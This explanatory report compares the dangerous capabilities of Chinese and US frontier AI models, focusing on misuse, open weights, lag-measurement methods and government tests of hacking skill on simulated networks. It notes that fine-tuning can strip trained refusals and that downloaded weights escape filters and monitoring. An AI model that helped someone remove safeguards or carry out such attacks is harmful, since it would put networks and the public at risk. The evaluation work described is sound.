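# Whether Chinese and US frontier AI models will reach comparable dangerous capabilities, and why misuse crosses borders

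## What counts as a comparable dangerous capability

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at a given date, and nearly all of them come from companies in the United States and China. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many tests, every frontier model from 2023 through 2025 was American, and the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that an American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, still ranked first on another such index on December 3, 2026. Whether the two countries' models are comparable in abilities that could do serious harm is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on definitions.

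### Developers, weights and safeguards

The leading American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their main Chinese counterparts are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares these seven developers, though Meta, Amazon and others also train large models.

A dangerous capability is one that could help someone cause large-scale harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or developing biological weapons. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) focuses on these two areas, grouping chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons with biological ones, because researchers flag them most often. Zhang also points out that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make a model worth paying for seem to be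 the ones that make it dangerous. For example, a company that improves its model's programming has probably also made it more useful for hacking.

Misuse occurs when a person, group or state deliberately uses a model to cause harm. It does not include accidents or cases where a model acts against its users' wishes. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a thief break in, depending on who is using it.

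Who gets to use a capability depends largely on access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input. A closed-weight model stays on computers its developer controls, and customers reach it through a service. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Intermediate arrangements exist, but Zhang places the critical boundary at public download. The leading US developers keep their best weights private. Moonshot publishes its own and has commercial reasons to do so. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organizations host the model on their own machines.

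Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Some are in the weights, because the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for a working exploit (a program or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do what an attacker wants). Others operate outside the model. Separate programs scan requests and answers, staff look for suspicious patterns of use, and the company can close an account, tighten a filter or shut the service down.

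Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so a person who runs downloaded weights on other hardware can avoid both. Refusals are trained into the weights, but an attacker can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can also add harmful abilities that the original model lacked. All of this can happen without the developer's knowledge.

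The developer also can't take the release back. Taking down the download page doesn't remove the copies people already have, and they can share those copies with others. The developer can publish a safer version, but users of the old one don't have to switch.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Zhang draws on, sorts protective measures into four layers: training, controls at deployment, monitoring after deployment, and the resilience of society. No single layer is reliable, so developers combine them. When a model's weights are public, its developer loses the deployment controls and monitoring, and can't count on the safeguards from training. Society then has to provide most of the protection, by patching software and watching for outbreaks.

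Open weights have benefits, including for defense, because more researchers can audit systems and look for vulnerabilities. Whether defenders or attackers gain more is unsettled. An attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to cover every opening. In early polling that Zhang cites, experts leaned toward attackers gaining more, at least in the short term.

### Parity and thresholds

"Comparable" can mean that the follower matches the leader on the same date, which is relative parity. It can also mean that the follower eventually reaches a capability threshold, a fixed level of ability at which a given kind of harm becomes feasible, regardless of what the leading model can do by then. People who argue about whether China has "caught up" often switch between these meanings.

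To illustrate the difference, suppose the leading country's best model scores 100 on a test of hacking skill in month 0 and gains 3 points a month, while the following country's best model is always eight months behind. Suppose also that a model can write a working exploit for an amateur at 112 points and break into a company's network with no human help at 130.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Leader has crossed | Follower has crossed |
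|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 76 | neither | neither |
| 4 | 112 | 88 | 112 | neither |
| 10 | 130 | 106 | both | neither |
| 12 | 136 | 112 | both | 112 |
| 18 | 154 | 130 | both | both |

The follower is always at least 24 points behind the leader, but it still crosses both thresholds, each eight months late. A follower that gained only 2 points a month would fall further behind every month and still cross both, reaching 112 in month 18 and 130 in month 27, when the leader would be at 181. Anyone with the follower's model could then break into the network. A follower would never cross the threshold only if its progress stopped below it.

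The reverse also holds: two models can be exactly level and both be harmless, if neither has reached a threshold.

The newsletter Interconnects describes the same pattern in the commercial market. Open models remain in "perpetual catch-up" with the best closed ones, but costs fall sharply once an open model can do a given task. A buyer or criminal with a fixed task doesn't need the best model.

A good objection to this way of thinking is that the capability needed for an attack can rise. In the timeline, defenders have eight months in which only the leader's model can break into the network. If they use that model to find and fix the holes, an attack in month 18 may take more than 130 points. The lag therefore still matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. How much it helps depends on what they do with that time and whether attackers could already get at the leader's model. Zhang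 discusses a related idea, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what is already within reach. An open release by the follower in month 18 would add a great deal of risk if the leader's safeguards had held since month 10, but less if criminals had been misusing the leader's model all along.

Most large AI companies now publish safety policies based on capability thresholds, a practice that governments and companies formalized at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under these policies, a company commits to applying set safeguards if a model's measured ability crosses a set level. Nearly all of the policies include thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model scores high enough, the company can decide not to release it publicly. Zhang cites Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, as an example.

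Real thresholds are much harder to locate than the ones in the table, partly because they depend on the attacker. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes (technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time). A model that adds nothing for a state laboratory may be decisive for a small group with a few thousand dollars. Testing is also limited. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

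Official findings often compare models with each other, which is easy to misread as a finding about whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release and was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Neither comparison establishes what GLM-5.2 could do to a network.

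### Three ways to measure a lag

A lag is the time between a leading model reaching a capability level and a follower matching it. Most published figures come from taking the follower's best model today and finding when the leader was at that level. But companies release models months apart, so the leader has rarely had a model with exactly the follower's score.

Take the two invented countries again, but let progress come in steps.

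| Month | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leader's model A | 100 |
| 2 | Follower's model P | 85 |
| 4 | Leader's model B | 112 |
| 6 | Follower's model Q | 88 |
| 8 | Leader's model C | 124 |
| 10 | Follower's model R | 109 |

How far behind is the follower when it releases R?

- **From the next model above.** The leader's closest model above 109 is B, from month 4, so the lag is 6 months. This is an underestimate, since R hasn't quite matched B.
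- **From the next model below.** The closest model below 109 is A, from month 0, so the lag is 10 months. This is an overestimate, since R is well past A.
- **From fitted trend lines.** The leader's scores lie on a line that starts at 100 and rises 3 points a month. The best-fitting straight line through P, Q and R also rises 3 points a month and stands at 106 in month 10. The leader's line passed 106 in month 2, so the lag is 8 months.

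R's own score of 109 corresponds to month 3 on the leader's line, which would make the lag 7 months. The trend figure is a month longer because it also uses P and Q, and R did better than their results would have suggested. scaling01 still prefers trend lines because they use all the data and show whether a gap is growing or shrinking. However, the result depends on the kind of curve the analyst fits, and a real change of pace takes time to show up.

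scaling01 applied all three methods to Kimi K3 in July 2026. On a preliminary ECI score, the model fell between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March. Counting from the model above gave 4.37 months and counting from the model below gave 5.29. The trend lines gave 6.08, outside the bracket altogether.

The choice of test made a bigger difference than the choice of method. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, the bracket for Kimi K3 was only 1.22 to 1.61 months and the trend figure was 2.89. None of these numbers measures dangerous capability. None of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with Kimi K3 tested hacking, biology or chemistry. Even within hacking, the lag varies with the task. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four months behind on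 narrow tasks and seven months behind on longer simulated attacks.

Smaller measurement choices also change the lag. Raschka counts from the next model above and uses the day the weights became public, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the figure was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that Moonshot began selling access through its hosted service on October 23, before the weights could be downloaded. Counting from that date would cut the 64 days to 52. The lag also depends on what counts as matching. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were an average of four months behind in early 2026, treating an open model as level with an earlier closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. Requiring a strictly higher score would have raised the estimate to six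 months.

For thresholds, it is more useful to ask how long the follower will take to reach what the leader can do now, which requires a forecast. From the trend lines, scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach the estimated level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, in March 2027. That forward-looking lag of 11 months is nearly double the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3. The forecast now looks too slow, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 in Raschka's data by early November, and scaling01 had placed Fable 5 within about a point of Mythos Preview. But the two analyses use different indexes, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

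All of these methods also measure the lag from the date a company releases a model. Raschka and Epoch AI both caution that closed developers may have reached a given level earlier in private, which would make the true lag longer.

### China against the US, and open against closed

Many published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, but commentators often quote them as figures for China and the United States. Epoch AI found that the two gaps were very similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open while the leading American models were closed. But the national gap concerns what each country's companies and government can build, while the open-closed gap concerns when people in any country can get a capability without enforceable safeguards.

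Amazon released Ergo, an American model with open weights, on December 1, 2026. Two days later, Raschka put it 177 days behind the closed frontier and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, so China led the United States by about three months among open models. Even that order depends on the test. Amazon (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo 77.9 to 74.2 on a public programming benchmark but lost 58.6 to 65.4 on Amazon's private tasks. The same comparison includes Mistral Large 4, an open French model.

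Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, by contrast, is a Chinese flagship that outsiders cannot download. Its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, was the first Max model with public weights, which became available only in August 2026, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Withholding Qwen4-Max's weights is therefore a smaller change than Stan (2026) suggests by contrasting it with earlier Qwen flagships in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Alibaba plans to release the weights of the smaller Qwen4 models.

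Alibaba says that Qwen4-Max beats both Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at programming, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). But it came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's announcement. If it proves to be the best Chinese model, the national gap will shrink, but Kimi K3.1 Pro will still set the open-closed gap. A stronger successor to Ergo could narrow the open-closed gap without bringing China any closer to the United States.

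## DeepSeek V4 Pro and the size of the overall gap

### Before and after DeepSeek-R1

Some estimates once put China as much as five years behind the United States in the most advanced AI, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that in May 2023 the best American models led the best Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks.

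Much of that lead had gone by the end of 2024. DeepSeek released its V3 model that December, and the research firm SemiAnalysis gave it 94.1 points on a composite of four tests, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with open weights on January 20, 2025. American technology stocks then temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. After R1, people mostly debated how many months, rather than years, the US was ahead.

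How close R1 came to the closed frontier depends on the test. Raschka puts it 130 days behind at release. CAISI's scores for R1, three later Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5 show a much bigger gap in some skills than in others. In the table, MMLU-Pro and GPQA test knowledge, SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems, and Cybench consists of hacking exercises.

| Model | Released | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SWE-Bench Verified | Cybench |
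|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 87.5 | 72.6 | 25.4 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 89.0 | 81.3 | 44.6 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 89.0 | 79.3 | 54.8 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 89.3 | 83.8 | 56.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 89.8 | 86.9 | 63.0 | 73.5 |

R1 was within three points of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, but it solved less than half as many of the software problems and less than a quarter as many of the hacking exercises. GPT-5 came out almost seven months later, so the comparison isn't a fair measure of the lag in January 2025. It still shows that Chinese models caught up on exam questions well before they could match American ones at long tasks with software tools. When Kimi K2 Thinking was released, CAISI considered it the most capable Chinese model, but it solved only 40% of the Cybench exercises.

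### CAISI's eight-month estimate

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI ran the weights on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on the Diamond subset of GPQA.

The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains. CAISI compared V4 Pro with two leading American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model.

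| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
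| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All five | Estimated ability (points) | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own test results had suggested that the model was only about two months behind, level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

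Three tests account for most of the disagreement. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many as V4 Pro. It also led by more than 30 points on both the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. On the other six benchmarks, its lead was at most seven points, and V4 Pro matched it on PUMaC.

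V4 Pro had similar overall ability to GPT-5.4 mini and was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks for which CAISI compared costs. Its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's on one benchmark to 41% more on another.

### How the scale works

The bottom row of the table comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. A student who answers 60% of a hard exam correctly may know more than one who answers 80% of an easy exam correctly, so the method estimates question difficulty and student ability together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

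Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates both by finding the values that best explain which models solved which tasks, giving each of the five domains equal weight.

CAISI then converts the results into points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With A for the model's ability in points and D for the task's difficulty, the formula becomes

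p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

V4 Pro, with an ability of 800, has a 50% chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 800, which is odds of 1 to 1. Opus 4.6 is almost exactly 200 points stronger, so its odds are about 10^(200/400), or 3.16 to 1, and its chance of success is about 3.16/4.16, or 76%. GPT-5.5 is 460 points stronger than V4 Pro, which gives it odds of about 14 to 1 and a 93% chance.

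The effect of a 200-point lead depends on the starting chance of success. It would raise a 50% chance to 76%, a 10% chance to 26%, and a 90% chance only to 97%. This is useful when models are close to the maximum score on some tests, because a rise from 90% to 97% on a mathematics test can reflect as much extra ability as a rise from 50% to 76% on a harder one. However, the formula applies to single tasks. A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so two models' total scores usually differ by less than the formula gives for one task of medium difficulty.

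CAISI converts the gap from points to months by comparing trend lines fitted to each country's strongest models. For the V4 Pro evaluation, it used results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. This assumption fits V4 Pro badly, because the model was close to the frontier in mathematics but far from it in hacking. Its score of 800 and its eight-month lag are both averages across these areas.

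### Objections to CAISI's estimate

Some readers distrusted the result because of who had produced it. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggested that either DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks, or the US government was reporting that American models did best on tests only the government could run. The commenter added that a Chinese evaluation might well reach the opposite conclusion.

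Only PortBench really fits the second reading, because CAISI built it and has not published it. The private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, and CTF-Archive-Diamond draws on challenges from an Arizona State University platform. Even without the two private tests, V4 Pro scores 32% on the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, against 71% for GPT-5.5, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks.

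Private tests are also useful because questions from public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train for the skills those benchmarks test. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a similar split. Open models were roughly eight to ten months behind closed ones on eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on nine public ones.

But CAISI's table is weak evidence that DeepSeek in particular had tuned its model for public tests. V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from middling ones, wherever they come from.

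Another objection concerns the choice of tasks. CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not pick tests based on results. If so, it could not have cherry-picked after the fact, as a developer can when choosing which scores to publish. The suite may still be poorly balanced. Abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of the weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the nine benchmarks in that domain.

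In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, CAISI judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it. The assessment contains no abstract-reasoning results, so some of the fall in the gap from eight months to six may come from dropping a test on which V4 Pro had done badly, rather than from Chinese progress.

Small choices in how to run a test also affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics questions, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and computing budgets. Such differences could favor either country's models.

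Critics in the Hacker News discussion also complained that CAISI had left out two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. The complaint seems fair, since CAISI claimed only that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than Opus 4.6 from February, according to *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a post arguing that the lag was under two months.

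### Epoch's index and whether the gap was widening

CAISI's evaluation gives a lag of roughly eight months. It does not claim that Chinese models are losing ground, and the size of the lag alone does not show that they are. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented the evaluation as evidence that they were, and the title of the Hacker News discussion made the same claim.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better place to look for a trend because it goes back to 2023. It also uses item response theory, but at the level of whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A further number, the slope, reflects how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. In simplified form,

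expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is its slope. A benchmark with a steep slope is good at telling similar models apart. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so its points are not the same size as CAISI's.

Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months for 2023 through 2025, but individual lags ranged from four to 14 months. One of the shorter lags began on March 25, 2025, when Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.0. Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3 on July 25, exactly four months later. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 with a score of 146.8, went unmatched for longer. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out between September and December, all scored below it.

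These scores lend some support to the claim of a widening gap, at least for the second half of 2025. In July, Alibaba's score of 145.3 was about two points below the best American score, 147.4 for xAI's Grok 4. By late November, the best Chinese score had barely moved, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0, which widened the gap to almost nine points.

The gap then shrank again, to four or five points. In July 2026, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, against 160 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. scaling01's trend lines still do not cross, because Anthropic's scores had been rising by 25 points a year and Moonshot's by 13.8. Without Mythos Preview, whose score is an estimate, Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, was surprised that the leading closed models had not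 pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have.

The gap grew when American companies released several strong models in a row and shrank when a Chinese company released a large one, so these results don't fit a steady trend in either direction very well.

Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2. The low end is about level with DeepSeek-R1, while the high end would have put Qwen3-Max ahead of every American model available when it came out. The average lag across many models is therefore more reliable than the lag of any one model.

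The seven-month average stops at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's 2026 figures compare open models with closed ones. Epoch estimated the gap in early 2026 at eight points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the lag at four months. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is close to Epoch's seven months, but they measure different things. Epoch averaged the gap over three years, while CAISI measured one model in April 2026. The estimates also aren't fully independent, because both use item response theory and some of the same public benchmarks.

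### What Stanford's 2.7% measures

Stanford HAI's AI Index said that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7% in March 2026. This seems to contradict estimates that Chinese models lag by seven or eight months.

The percentage comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

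The 2.7% is a percentage of a rating whose zero point is arbitrary. Only differences between ratings predict which model voters will prefer. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would fall to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would rise to 8.4%, but the predictions would stay the same. The 39-point difference is more informative. Under the standard chess formula, which has the same form as CAISI's, it means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

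The 2.7% gap can't be converted into months without knowing when the best American model was at 1,464, or at least how fast American ratings were rising. Stanford HAI's figures show the top American rating rising from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is a little over five months. This estimate is crude because ratings rise in jumps, but it suggests that most of the apparent contradiction comes from expressing the gap in different units.

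The remaining difference may come from what Arena measures. If two models both answer an everyday question well, voters have little reason to prefer the stronger one, even if only that model could solve a much harder problem. DeepSeek-R1 trailed o1 by five Arena points in February 2025, but it looked much weaker in CAISI's tests on software and hacking. Stanford HAI also discusses research suggesting that companies can adapt models to Arena by trying out several variants and by training on Arena data. I would give voters' preferences little weight when judging hacking or weapons work, where a result has to function.

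Later percentages very likely come from different measures. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). That 12-month period includes March, when Stanford HAI reported 2.7%. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. If these figures all used the same measure, the gap would have more than doubled between March and June and then halved by October.

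### Estimates since Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 renewed debate over the size of the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for at least another six months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He accepted that the lag had shortened but added that "the months are denser now" because models were improving faster.

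Part of the dispute is about which American models to count. The post that put the lag at under two months excluded Mythos, which Anthropic was already using internally in February 2026. Its author thought the true gap was about six months with Mythos included. scaling01 similarly argues that American companies were holding back their strongest models, and that their longer safety testing could hide another month of the lead. Released models are the relevant comparison for misuse by the general public, but unreleased models also count when assessing what a government or a developer's chosen partners could do.

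The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro are just as mixed. In October, it scored 55 points on Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, as Willison noted. A few weeks later, it was the best open-weight model on Agent Arena but 13th overall, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Agent Arena ranks models by how they perform in users' real working sessions. By December 3, Kimi trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 337 to 368 on the index Raschka uses. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the prospect of Chinese models lagging by up to nine months, partly because of export controls on chips.

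I estimate the overall lag in 2026 at between three and eight months. The shorter figures come mainly from public tests, and the longer ones from tests that include private tasks. The lag in a particular dangerous capability can differ from the overall lag. In July, CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall ability to that of an American model from December 2025, but its hacking skill to that of one from February 2026.

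## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: measuring the gap in hacking skill

The most detailed public measurement of the lag in hacking is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight hacking model at its release. It concluded that they performed like closed American models released four to seven months earlier. In internal tests, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

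### The narrow tasks and "The Last Ones"

The study used 70 of AISI's narrow tasks, each of which tests a specific skill, such as finding flaws in software, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites or breaking weak encryption.

| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience | 18 |
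| Apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years in security | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with 10 or more years in security | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest hacking models of February. This four-month lag held at all four levels of difficulty, although the expert level had only eight tasks, too few for a precise comparison. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed ones.

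AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines across four subnets. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

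On this test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so it was almost seven months behind. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model for hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro must therefore have been more than seven months behind the frontier here, so the headline estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 well but is too low for V4 Pro.

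This also makes it harder to say how much the gap has narrowed since 2025. The 2026 figure is based on two models, and AISI published only a range for 2025, not the underlying scores. But the four-month lag on the narrow tasks is shorter than any lag AISI measured in 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed somewhat.

### Why the lag was longer on the range

A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose one model succeeds at each step 98% of the time and another 95% of the time. They would score three points apart on a test of single steps. If any failure ended the attack, the better model would complete all 32 steps in 52% of its runs and the weaker one in 19%. On average, they would complete 23 and 15 steps. In real attacks, a failed step matters less because a model can retry it or look for another way in, but the weaker model still falls further behind as the attack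 gets longer.

On The Last Ones, though, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. This pattern doesn't look like steady attrition. The model may have lacked a hacking skill that the next steps required, or it may have had the skills but failed to keep a long plan going. AISI notes that its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

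A separate evaluation favors the second. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and tested it on short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended research on real software. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the model did best on the short tasks, solving three that required several steps of exploitation and a change of approach after a first failure. It solved none of the multi-stage scenarios, where it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to finish the attack. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on these scenarios, even though Irregular considered GLM-5.2's techniques about as sophisticated as theirs.

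Some of the extra lag may come from the timing of Anthropic's releases. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart, so a model that falls slightly short of Opus 4.6 is matched to Opus 4.5 instead, which raises its measured lag from four months to almost seven. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges.

Neither result shows what GLM-5.2 could do to a well-defended company. AISI's ranges have no human defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. A model that gets far on The Last Ones might be caught early on a real network. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

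### What attackers can buy with a larger budget

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro solved every time, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. AISI didn't run the Chinese models through their developers' own services, so actual costs may differ.

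An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help only if the failures are partly due to luck, because repetition won't get a model past a step it can't do.

*Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*, a study by the safety organization Lyptus Research, measured AI models' hacking skill in hours of human work (summarized in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). Ten security professionals helped estimate how long an expert would need for each of 291 tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon was just over three hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6. Z.ai's GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

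The 5.7-month lag happened to equal the doubling time of the frontier's horizon since 2024. GLM-5 was about one doubling behind, so it could handle tasks roughly half as long as the trend for closed models would predict.

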